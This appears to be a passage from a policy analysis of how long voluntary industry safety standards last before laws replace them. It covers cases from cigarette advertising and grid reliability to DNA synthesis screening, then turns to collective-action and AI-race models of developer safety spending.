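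Calfee (1985), an FTC economist giving his own views rather than the agency's, argues in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* that competition had been pushing makers to reveal the dangers of smoking, because a firm could win customers by presenting its rivals' cigarettes as worse than its own. Between 1957 and 1960, when makers competed to advertise low tar and nicotine, the average levels in the cigarettes people bought fell by more than a third. An agreement with the FTC stopped those advertisements in 1960, and the decline slowed. The 1964 code kept nearly all such claims out of advertising. When the FTC reversed its position in 1966 and began to encourage them, Lorillard, which was about to launch a low-tar brand, left the code, and American Tobacco soon followed.

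On this account, the code did some harm even when cigarette makers obeyed it, because it protected them from competition over safety. The amount of harm is uncertain because, as Calfee acknowledges, smokers of low-tar brands may inhale more deeply to compensate.

Congress slowed the regulators down. The FTC issued its cigarette warning rule on 23 June 1964, less than six months after the Surgeon General's report, but a House committee asked the agency to wait. The law that President Johnson signed on 27 July 1965 put a mild warning on packs and barred any requirement for warnings in advertisements until 1 July 1969. Some members of Congress had urged him to veto it because they thought it protected only the industry.

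The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could also regulate cigarette advertising through the broadcasters it licensed. In June 1967 it ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give a significant amount of time to messages against smoking. In February 1969, with the bar on warnings about to expire, it announced plans to ban the advertisements altogether. That July the cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on radio and television by September 1970.

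No tobacco company would want to stop advertising on television while its rivals continued, and if they all stopped together, broadcasters might sue them for collusion. According to Time's *Tobacco the Dike Breaks*, the companies therefore asked for protection from antitrust law. A statute solved the problem by forcing all their advertisements off the air at once. President Nixon signed it on 1 April 1970, and the ban began on 2 January 1971.

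By then, the code had been in force for five years and three months. The response lag, counted from the FTC's 1967 report, was nearly three years. But the code and the statute match only loosely, because the code governed what advertisements could contain, while the statute governed where they could appear.

Once the advertisements had gone, stations no longer had to broadcast messages against smoking, though the FCC allowed them to continue as a public service. Calfee cites evidence that the industry favoured the ban and was likely to gain from it. The companies also shifted their marketing money away from advertising. The Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994) reports that advertising fell from 82% of tobacco marketing in 1970 to 17% in 1991, while total marketing spending rose from $1.22 billion in 1980 to $4.65 billion in 1991. Most of it went to discounts, gifts and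 payments to shops.

### The electricity grid

In response to a 1965 blackout across the American Northeast, utilities founded a council in June 1968 that is now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It began as a voluntary organisation that wrote rules for planning and operating the grid. Utilities on a shared grid have a weakest-link problem, since one company's mistake can cut power in several states.

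The voluntary arrangement lasted for years after the first signs of trouble. After a large blackout in the West in 1996, the western utilities set up their own compliance programme, as the timeline in Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11* shows. Draft bills for mandatory standards were circulating as early as 1998 (First and Faugust, 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*). None of them passed for seven years.

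On 14 August 2003, a much larger blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where a utility had let trees grow too close to its lines, and investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules. A joint task force of the two governments recommended mandatory standards. Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* explains that Congress adopted them in the Energy Policy Act of 8 August 2005 and introduced penalties for violations.

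The voluntary regime therefore lasted 37 years and two months. The response lag was just under two years if measured from the 2003 blackout, but about nine years if measured from the 1996 blackout, so the grid is either one of the fastest cases here or the slowest.

Utilities and regulators then took another 22 months to make the duties enforceable. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) finished its procedural rules on 2 February 2006, according to FERC's *Electric Reliability*. FERC chose NERC as the standard-setting body that July, and the standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The phase-in would probably have taken longer if NERC had not started early. Between November 2004 and April 2005, before the Act passed, NERC had rewritten its old policies as 90 measurable standards, which it still expected utilities to follow voluntarily.

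The voluntary regime gave Congress a reason to leave the matter alone for decades, but it also supplied the rules, staff and organisation that the law then used. Rick Sergel, then head of NERC, told ElectricNet (2007) that voluntary guidelines had worked very well up to a point but "were not enough".

It is harder to tell how much the law improved reliability, because very large blackouts are so rare that ten years without one would be little evidence that the law worked. Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* asked in 2017 whether the benefits had justified the compliance costs, and argued that standards alone would not keep up with new threats.

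### Offshore drilling

In May 1993 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published a recommended practice for managing safety on offshore platforms. It set out how a company should analyse hazards, write operating procedures, control changes to equipment, maintain it and audit the results. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had considered requiring something similar but decided instead to encourage companies to follow the industry's practice. Each operator could adopt all of it, part of it or none.

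In June 2009 the agency changed its mind and proposed to make four parts of the recommended practice compulsory: hazard analysis, operating procedures, changes to equipment, and maintenance. Its review of offshore accidents had pointed to failures in these areas. Operators, including BP, objected that the voluntary programmes were working.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig, drilling a well for BP, exploded and killed 11 people. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. The agency's successor published a final rule on 15 October 2010, less than six months after the explosion. The rule went further than the 2009 proposal by making the industry's entire document binding. Operators had until 15 November 2011 to comply.

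The voluntary practice had lasted 17 years and five months. BP already had its own safety-management system before the accident, so the explosion was evidence about the quality of such systems as much as about the lack of a legal duty to have one. The government seems to have accepted this later, when it amended the rule in 2013 to require audits led by accredited outsiders. As with blackouts, the accidents that matter most are so rare that a few years without one can't show whether the rule works.

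### Carbon dioxide from European cars

In July 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that new cars its members sold in the European Union would emit an average of no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. The Japanese and Korean associations soon made the same promise for 2009, so nearly all large carmakers took part.

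The promised 140 grams was an average for each association, and no single company had a target. A maker of heavy, powerful cars could leave the reductions to makers of small ones, and nobody could fine any of them if the average stayed too high.

The average fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to around 160 in 2006, but this was too slow. The Union collected figures on new cars every year, so the shortfall was foreseeable. In February 2007, nearly two years before the first deadline, the Commission concluded that the voluntary approach would not succeed and said it would propose a law. On 23 April 2009, the Union adopted Regulation 443/2009, which set an average of 130 grams, gave each maker its own target, and charged makers for every gram over their target. The duty applied to 65% of a maker's cars in 2012 and to all of them by 2015.

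Average emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and by nearly 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2015. High fuel prices, a recession and new car taxes explain part of the faster fall. These figures also come from laboratory tests, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road widened over the same years. The law required carmakers to meet the test, and real emissions fell by less than the official figures.

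### Furniture that tips over

A chest of drawers can fall on a small child who climbs it. In 2000 the standards body ASTM published a voluntary stability standard for such furniture in the United States. In its main test, a chest on a hard, level floor had to stay upright with a 50-pound weight hanging from one open drawer. But children often open several drawers at once, and many bedrooms have carpet, which makes a chest less stable.

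The standard therefore required too little, and some firms did not meet even that. In June 2016, after several children had died, IKEA recalled 29 million chests in the United States, including its popular Malm range. The chests failed the voluntary test unless the owner fixed them to a wall.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission already had the power to regulate furniture, but its founding statute limits how it can use that power. It must rely on a voluntary standard if following the standard would adequately reduce the risk and many firms are likely to follow it. To impose its own rule, it must first show that one of those conditions isn't met. An industry can make this harder by revising its standard while the agency is collecting evidence, because the agency then has to assess the new version. The Commission formally began work on a furniture rule in November 2017 and published one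 in November 2022.

A month later, Congress passed the STURDY Act, which bereaved parents had campaigned for since 2016. It became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a large spending bill. The act required the Commission to mandate tests that reflect carpet, loaded drawers and the weight of children up to 60 pounds. It also let the Commission adopt a revised industry standard that met those conditions. The Commission did so, and the tougher standard became compulsory for furniture made from 1 September 2023. The voluntary standard had lasted about 22 years, and the act became law six and a half years after the IKEA recall.

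### The six cases side by side

| Case | Life of the standard | Response lag | Phase-in | Trigger | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway couplers | 5 to 6 years | Up to 5 years | 4 years 10 months by statute, about 7 years in practice | Casualty figures, campaigners and unions | Hundreds of railroads |
| Cigarette advertising | 5 years 3 months | Nearly 3 years | 9 months | The FCC's proposed ban | 9 makers |
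| Electricity grid | 37 years 2 months | 2 years (9 years from the 1996 blackout) | 1 year 10 months | The 2003 blackout | Hundreds of utilities |
| Offshore drilling | 17 years 5 months | 6 months | 1 year 1 month | Deepwater Horizon | About 130 operators |
| European cars | 10 years 9 months | 2 years 2 months | 2 years 8 months, longer for full effect | A forecast that makers would miss the target | About 20 makers |
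| Furniture | About 22 years | 6 years 6 months | 8 months | Children's deaths and a parents' campaign | Hundreds of makers and importers |

The median standard lasted about 14 years, and the figure would be higher if the list included codes that no law has yet replaced. The response lags are much shorter. In drilling, the voluntary practice had been in place for nearly 17 years before the accident, and the rule followed within six months. Most of a standard's life seems to pass before anyone has clear proof that it has failed. That may be because the standard works for a while, or because nobody is collecting the evidence. The European agreement came with yearly figures for new cars, and the Commission declared that it had failed before the deadline.

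The length of the phase-in depends mostly on what firms have to change. Cigarette makers only had to stop buying airtime, and furniture makers only had to alter new products. Railroads had to refit cars already in service, which explains why the coupler law took seven years to come fully into force. A government can shorten the phase-in by applying a rule to new products first, but the old ones then stay in use.

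The number of firms in an industry has no clear relation to how quickly a law follows a documented failure. Laws came soonest for about 130 drilling companies, later for some 20 carmakers, and a little later still for the nine cigarette makers.

### Visible disasters

A disaster could speed up a law by getting millions of people to care about the same problem in the same week. In Maxwell and colleagues' model of how firms forestall regulation, the money and effort needed to campaign for a law protect firms from it. A disaster reduces both because people no longer have to find out about the problem or find one another.

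| | An agency could already regulate | No agency could |
|---|---|---|
| One visible disaster | Drilling: 6 months | Grid: 2 years |
| No single disaster | Cigarettes: nearly 3 years; furniture: 6 years 6 months | European cars: 2 years 2 months; couplers: up to 5 years |

The two cases that involved a disaster had the shortest lags between voluntary standards and binding rules. Coupling accidents and falling furniture killed people one at a time, in different places, and national news rarely reported the deaths together. This fits the idea that the lag depends on whether the harm happens all at once, as well as on its size.

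A disaster creates pressure to act, but the response can be another voluntary standard. Only one of the grid's three large blackouts led to a law. The 1965 blackout led the utilities to create a voluntary council, and the 1996 blackout led to a regional compliance programme and some draft bills. Bhopal and Three Mile Island were also followed by voluntary programmes.

In 2003, by contrast, a bill was ready. Lawmakers had been discussing mandatory grid standards for five years, and Mondaq (2005) notes that many people had called for them since the late 1990s. In drilling, the agency had published its proposal ten months before the explosion. In both cases officials could strengthen an existing draft instead of working out what to require while the public was waiting. A draft is not enough on its own, since the furniture bill was ready in 2016 but took more than six years to become law. A draft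 combined with a disaster seems effective at producing binding rules, though only two cases support this.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the cases without a disaster. A rig explosion provides an agreed starting date, but when harm builds up slowly the starting date is a matter of judgement, and choosing an early one makes the response look slow. If the count for drilling started with the agency's June 2009 proposal, the lag would be 16 months, which is still short but less remarkable.

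### Agencies that could already act

Drilling and the grid are the best pair for testing whether an agency's existing powers speed up the response, because both had a disaster and a draft. The drilling agency used a statute it already had, and the new duty applied 19 months after the explosion. FERC had no authority over reliability standards until Congress granted it, and utilities faced enforceable duties 46 months after the blackout. Some of the difference has other causes, since the drilling rule mostly adopted a document the industry had already published, and officials worked on the rule while oil was still flowing. But the grid also required extra steps. Congress took almost two years to pass the Act, and FERC took almost another year to approve a standard-setting body.

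The same agency had the power to make the practice mandatory throughout the 17 years when it left the practice voluntary for drilling companies. Having that power can help an agency respond quickly to a disaster, but a voluntary standard can still last a long time beforehand, because the agency may need a reason to act and the standard gives it a reason to wait.

Legal limits can also weaken an agency's existing power. The FTC issued a rule on cigarette warnings in less than six months, faster than any of the other regulators, but Congress then took away its power to require them for four years. The Consumer Product Safety Commission kept its power but had to prove that the industry's own standard was inadequate before it could act. Because of these two agencies, the table's lower left cell does not look fast. Existing powers look like a strong advantage if one counts only agencies that were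 free to act and had decided to, but this is partly because that count excludes the slow cases.

Lists of replaced standards also omit some of what agencies achieve. In August 1970 the FTC proposed a rule requiring cigarette makers to disclose tar and nicotine in their advertisements. It suspended the proposal in December, when the makers agreed to do so voluntarily, and Klebe reports that every cigarette advertisement conformed a year later. The agency got the disclosures it wanted within 16 months, but a table like the one above would leave out the episode because it ended in a voluntary agreement.

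Existing powers may matter most by changing what firms face if no statute passes. When a binding rule is coming anyway, firms have less to gain by blocking a statute and more to gain by helping to write it. In the three American cases that did not follow a single disaster, firms already faced another binding rule that they liked less than the statute. Railroads faced a different coupler law in each state. Cigarette makers faced the FCC's ban and, until they stopped broadcasting advertisements, compulsory messages against smoking. Furniture makers faced the Commission's new rule, which their main trade association opposed while supporting the STURDY Act.

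## Voluntary standards that no statute replaced

The six voluntary standards compared above lasted a median of about 14 years, but all six ended in a binding rule. Other American standards are still in use after 17 to 58 years, and no federal statute has replaced them. They cover film ratings, advertising claims, video game ratings, research on recombinant DNA, online privacy and orders for synthetic DNA. The lack of a statute doesn't prove that a standard worked, since the harm may have been small, another rule may have addressed it, or legislators may have been deadlocked.

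### Films and video games

In April 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a Dallas film classification ordinance as too vague. Other cities were still free to try clearer wording, so the film studios faced the prospect of a different ordinance in each city. That November their trade association began rating films itself, and cinemas agreed to restrict children's access to the most adult films.

The Constitution was the main obstacle to a law on film ratings, so none of the four explanations fits them very well. The Supreme Court had held in 1952 that the First Amendment protects films, and lower courts later stopped local governments from giving the association's labels the force of law. Legislators who disliked the ratings could lawfully put very little in their place, so the system's survival for 58 years is weak evidence that it protects children well.

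There is better evidence that video game ratings worked. In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games, and Lieberman then introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission. The industry set up its own ratings board in 1994, and the bill did not advance. At first shops largely ignored the labels. In 2000 the FTC sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy games rated for adults, and 85% of them succeeded, but by 2011 only 13% did.

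California banned the sale of violent games to minors anyway, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck the ban down. The majority noted that the voluntary system already did much of what the state wanted, and held that closing the modest gap that remained could not justify restricting speech. A voluntary standard that works can therefore make a law both less urgent and harder to defend in court. This applies mainly to laws about speech, since a legislature doesn't need that kind of justification to require, for example, a valve on a stove.

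### Advertising and recombinant DNA

In 1971 advertisers, advertising agencies and the Better Business Bureaus set up a body to judge whether national advertisements are truthful. Most complaints come from competitors. The body cannot fine anyone, but it can refer an advertiser that ignores it to the FTC, which has had power over deceptive advertising since 1938. Congress had no reason to replace the voluntary system with a ban on deception, because the law already banned deception and the voluntary system mostly offered a quicker way to settle disputes under that ban.

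The recombinant DNA guidelines came from scientists' own worries. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. Scientists paused certain experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss how to resume safely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that set containment levels for different experiments. The guidelines also call for a committee at each institution to oversee the work (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

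The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so universities had to follow them, while companies without federal money could choose whether to comply. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in the late 1970s to extend the guidelines to everyone, but none passed. By then, new experiments suggested that the danger was much smaller than the scientists at Asilomar had feared, and NIH began to relax the rules. Congress passed no statute mainly because the harm looked small, though the funding condition also made one less necessary.

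### Online privacy

In 1998 a coalition of large companies published guidelines on how websites should handle personal information. The FTC gave self-regulation time to work, then surveyed websites in 2000 to check. In a random sample of busy sites that collected personal information, only 20% at least partly followed all four practices the agency considered basic. In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. A new chairman withdrew the request the following year.

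Congress has since come close to passing a comprehensive privacy law. Mondaq's *House GOP Unveils Landmark Comprehensive Privacy Draft Alongside GLBA Proposal* (2026) explains why two bipartisan bills failed. The 2022 bill lost momentum because California lawmakers opposed federal preemption of their state's law and Senator Maria Cantwell wanted individuals to have a stronger right to sue. Cantwell co-sponsored a second bill in 2024, which passed a House subcommittee in May. Its sponsors revised it to address Republican concerns about its breadth and the right to sue, but it never reached the full committee's vote in June.

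House Republicans introduced another bill, the SECURE Data Act, on 22 April 2026, this time without consulting Democrats. It would displace state privacy laws and give individuals no right to sue. Mondaq's *The SECURE Data Act* (2026) reports that authorities would have to give a company at least 45 days to correct a violation before taking action. At a subcommittee hearing in June, supporters presented the bill as an extension of nearly two dozen state laws and opponents called it too weak, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. In September, *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, counted 49 federal privacy bills.

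Both parties have backed a federal online privacy law, but they are deadlocked over what it should contain. State laws may also have made agreement harder. Differing state coupler laws led the railroads to prefer a single federal rule, and companies now have a similar reason to want one on privacy. But representatives of states with strong privacy laws can vote against a weaker federal replacement. Anyone doing business in those states already has legal duties, so protecting online privacy in the United States is no longer voluntary in practice.

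Privacy also complicates the earlier finding that binding rules usually followed within a few years of a documented failure. If the FTC's survey in 2000 counts as good documentation, the wait for a federal privacy law has already passed 26 years. The longest wait in the six cases where law replaced a voluntary standard was nine years, on the least favourable count. A list of cases that ended in law leaves out failures that nobody responded to, so it makes governments look quicker than they are.

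### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can send a DNA sequence to a company and receive the molecule by post. Someone planning an attack could order parts of a dangerous virus this way, so many companies compare orders with the genomes of known pathogens and check who the customer is.

Epstein and colleagues trace the practice of screening DNA orders to a few firms in the early 2000s. In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company to order a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome, which was delivered to a London house. Seven DNA makers formed a consortium that summer to reduce misuse and influence regulation. They wanted to influence regulation partly because a 2004 law against making the smallpox virus was so broad that a firm might break it by accident. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

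In 2009 competition on cost threatened to lower the screening standard, but criticism was enough to stop it. Two of the largest makers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method in which software would check orders against a fixed list, with no human expert reviewing the results. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and the two makers had dropped the plan by September. On 19 November both joined three other companies in announcing a stricter protocol that included human review of suspicious matches.

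The federal government followed in October 2010 with its own voluntary guidance. Officials chose guidance because it was easier to update than a statute as the science changed, and because it needed no new regulatory system. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that voluntary compliance was pervasive. However, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that smaller providers were still inconsistent by 2024.

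Screening has also become harder to pay for. Epstein and his co-authors note that the price of DNA was falling while expert review remained expensive, so each order left less money to cover the check. A firm that skips screening can charge less than its competitors. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a DNA maker that screens its orders, calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system". This is close to a weakest-link problem, because a buyer refused by nine companies can try a tenth.

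Like other firms that have already paid to comply, the larger DNA makers now want a law that covers their competitors. In June 2026, leaders of some of these companies signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the other signatories.

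The law changed twice in the autumn of 2026. California enacted a screening law on 30 September. According to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), anyone who makes synthetic DNA in the state or sells it to customers there must follow the federal framework as revised in September 2024 and publish a statement saying so, or face a penalty of up to $5,000 a day. LegiScan's *CA AB70* records that an earlier California gene synthesis bill passed its final votes 67–0 and 35–0 in 2021 before the governor vetoed it.

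On 5 November the White House replaced the framework that California had just written into law. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that a federal standards agency has verified. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

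A supplier can still ignore the policy and sell only to private customers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A future president could also revise the policy without a vote in Congress. Two bills would close the gap. The Senate bill, introduced on 29 January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Both bills were still pending in mid-November, when NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, urged Congress to merge them and pass the result early in 2027.

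The reason there is no statute has therefore changed. In the 2010s the large firms complied and nobody had used ordered DNA in an attack, so there was little pressure to legislate. Since about 2022 both parties and much of the industry have supported a law, and the obstacle has been Congress. Mehta and Hopkins point out that Congress has been passing very few bills of any kind, and that disputes over jurisdiction can hold up even bipartisan ones.

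The voluntary period produced a record-keeping standard that the government could use. The companies' 2009 protocol asked members to keep screening records for eight years, and the 2026 policy requires certified suppliers to keep them for at least eight. This is a small sign that the voluntary period helped prepare for a law rather than delay one, although the 17-year gap is long.

### Counting standards that are still in force

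Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how long patients live after an operation, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. Leaving those patients out would make the operation look deadlier than it is, and counting them as having died on the last day would be nearly as bad. If a patient is alive after ten years, researchers know that the patient's survival time is at least ten years. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and they call the methods that use it survival analysis.

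A voluntary standard that is still in force is censored in the same sense, because its total lifespan is not yet known. Film ratings, for example, have lasted at least 58 years.

The most common method is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each successive age at which any standard ended, it multiplies the estimated share surviving by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of standards known to have reached that age and d is the number of those that ended at it. A censored standard counts in n only up to its present age.

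For this estimate, a voluntary standard ends when a federal rule, or a European Union rule for cars, binds the whole industry. State laws do not count, so the coupler standard ended with the federal act, although several states had already passed laws, and the privacy and DNA screening standards are still continuing. A condition on research funding does not count either, because a company can avoid it by doing without federally funded customers. Ages run to the end of November 2026, or to September for privacy. The coupler standard lasted five to six years and is counted as 5.5.

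| Age in years | What happens at that age | Standards that reached it | Estimated share still voluntary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | Statute on cigarette advertising | 12 | 92% |
| 5.5 | Statute on railway couplers | 11 | 83% |
| 10.8 | Regulation on European cars | 10 | 75% |
| 17.0 | DNA screening drops out | 9 | 75% |
| 17.4 | Rule on offshore drilling | 8 | 66% |
| 22 | Statute on furniture | 7 | 56% |
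| 28 | Online privacy drops out | 6 | 56% |
| 32 | Video game ratings drop out | 5 | 56% |
| 37.2 | Statute on the electricity grid | 4 | 42% |
| 50, 55 and 58 | Recombinant DNA, advertising and film ratings drop out | 3, 2 and 1 | 42% |

At 17.4 years, for example, eight standards were still under observation and one of them ended, so the share falls from 75% to seven eighths of 75%, or 66%. DNA screening is not one of the eight because it is only 17.0 years old and may not last to 17.4.

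The median, the age at which the share first falls to half or below, is 37 years, compared with 14 for the six replaced standards alone. The replaced standards lasted 16 years on average. The average for all twelve is about 35 years if only the first 58 years of each standard are counted. The full average is higher but cannot be calculated, because the estimated share never reaches zero. Treating the six continuing standards as if they had all ended in late 2026 would give an average of 28 years, which is also too low.

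These twelve cases are hand-picked, so the numbers illustrate the bias but can't be used to predict how long any other standard will last. The list has six continuing cases and six replaced ones because that split seemed convenient, so it doesn't show what share of all voluntary standards escape replacement. The median would rise if the list included ten more surviving codes, and fall if it included ten forgotten ones that a statute soon replaced. Codes that last are also more likely to be listed, because they have more time to become famous.

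Small changes in the definitions also affect the median greatly. If state laws count as endings for the last two cases, the privacy case ends after about 20 years, when California passed its general privacy law in 2018, and the DNA screening case ends after just under 17. The median then drops from 37 years to 20. Counting state laws would also shorten the coupler case, but the median would not change because that case is already one of the shortest. Leaving out advertising and recombinant DNA, where some binding rule always applied, would lower the median to 22. Every version of the median is above 14 years, but with only twelve cases, the estimate can't be much more precise than "a generation or so."

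The method also assumes that a standard that drops out faces the same future risk of replacement as others that have reached its age. This is doubtful here, because film ratings have constitutional protection that the electricity grid's voluntary rules never had, while DNA screening is the subject of two pending bills, both with strong support. A standard can also end without a statute, as Hollywood's earlier production code did when it collapsed in the 1960s and the studios replaced it with ratings. Statisticians call this a competing risk. A serious study would record such endings separately, because a code that its members abandon should not count as having survived.

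### Larger samples

Reviews of many schemes avoid some of the problems of a hand-picked dozen, but most assess how well voluntary standards perform rather than how long they last. In 2015 the RSPB, a British conservation charity, reviewed more than 150 voluntary schemes and found that over 80% performed poorly on at least one measure. Most had set unambitious targets, many missed even those, and low participation undermined many others.

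A scheme can easily perform poorly on at least one measure. For example, it could have demanding targets and good results but too few participating firms. A review like this can also only include schemes with enough published evidence to judge, which could bias the result in either direction. Governments may evaluate the schemes they care most about, while critics write about the ones that went wrong. The RSPB also campaigns for environmental laws, so it has an interest in the result.

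The OECD's 2003 study of environmental schemes reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Its case studies give more detail than a large review, but they are not a random sample either. The study also examined administrative costs, and it covered both stand-alone voluntary approaches and those that governments had combined with other policies. This distinction matters for the continuing cases because federal power backed both advertising review and the recombinant DNA guidelines.

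Neither review shows that laws soon replace weak schemes. If most voluntary schemes perform poorly and many still survive, a scheme's survival is poor evidence that it works well. Privacy is the clearest example among the six continuing cases, because its voluntary guidelines had a documented failure within two years and have still not led to a general federal law.

To estimate how long voluntary standards last, researchers would need a list compiled without knowledge of how each standard would end. They could take the 137 agreements in the European Commission's 1997 study, find out which of them a binding rule later replaced, which lapsed, and which are still running, and then apply the same calculation. They would have to allow for agreements that ended before 1997 and so never made the list. Even so, the estimated share of standards that survive would not depend on someone's choice of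 examples.

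## How the number of developers changes spending on safety

In the six industries where a law replaced a voluntary standard, the number of firms had no clear relation to how quickly the law followed a failure. The number may matter more for how much firms spend on safety before the law passes. In theory, having fewer firms could raise or lower that spending. A firm with few competitors receives more of the benefit of its own safety spending, but a firm racing one close rival may gain more by cutting corners than a firm racing nine.

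### Small groups and their largest members

The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known argument that small groups cooperate better in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He held that rational, self-interested people will not act in their common interest unless the group is quite small or something such as coercion makes them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom writes that this soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", a name that leaves out the exception for small groups.

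Lecture slides from UC San Diego give three reasons for the exception. A small group is easier to organise, each contribution makes a bigger difference, and each member gets a larger share of the benefit.

In small groups whose members differ in size, the largest member typically gains so much from a shared good that it pays for most of it, and the small members enjoy it for little or nothing. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small" in an encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (2008).

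The earlier formula shows both effects, with the stakes still at 100 and the industry still receiving 20% of the benefit of safety. A firm with share s wants total spending of 100s − 1, and spends nothing if others already spend that much.

| Industry | Largest firm's share of the benefit | Total safety spending | Below the industry's best | Below society's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal firms | 2% | 1 | 18 | 98 |
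| Four equal firms | 5% | 4 | 15 | 95 |
| One large firm and nine small ones | 10% | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| A single firm | 20% | 19 | 0 | 80 |

In the third row, the large firm holds half of the industry's stake and the nine small firms share the other half. The large firm pays the whole 9 and has a net gain of about 14. Each small firm pays nothing and gains about 2.6. Per percentage point of the benefit, the large firm gains 1.4 and a small firm gains 2.3. Two equal firms would also provide 9, but they could split the cost.

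Concentration closes the gap between what firms spend on safety separately and what they would choose to spend together, but it doesn't change the other 80 units, because a single firm still receives only a fifth of the benefit.

Having fewer firms also helps in the weakest-link case, where everyone gets only the lowest level of protection that any firm provides. Raising that level by one unit costs 10 with ten firms and 4 with four. Four equal firms would reach a level of 4, compared with 1 for ten firms, but the best level for society also rises, from 9 to 24.

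These results assume that the industry's stake is a fixed amount that firms divide among themselves. That is reasonable for future profits and a shared reputation, but wrong for the lives of founders and staff, because a founder who dies in a catastrophe loses just as much whether or not other founders die too. If each firm's stake were 2% however many firms there were, total spending would be 1 with either one firm or ten. Olson's advantage of small groups is therefore weaker for catastrophes that would kill the developers themselves.

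The formula also leaves out the race to release products first. Several models include this race, with different assumptions about what firms choose and what determines who wins.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is ability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level. Once a team has won, the losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities.

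A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins, and with n equal teams that happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. The two balance when

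s = μ/(en),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. Extra teams lower s because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes the disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with an enmity of 0.5. When μ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible ability to the highest. When μ = 5, ability matters much more.

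| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own ability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The percentages are the chance of a disaster. Having more teams usually raises it, but in the second row, more teams lower it when ability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins when there are five. Because such exceptions are narrow, Armstrong and colleagues favour encouraging teams to merge.

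The table also shows that teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about ability, since a team that learns a rival is close behind has reason to drop precautions. Firms can still let outsiders in to build trust, as advised earlier, because inspections can show how carefully a developer tests its models without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that the race ends when one developer wins. Developers now release one AI system after another, and several sell competing systems at the same time. In the model, a careless developer in fifth place harms nobody, but a real one can still do harm if its system helps an attacker.

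### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In the second model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

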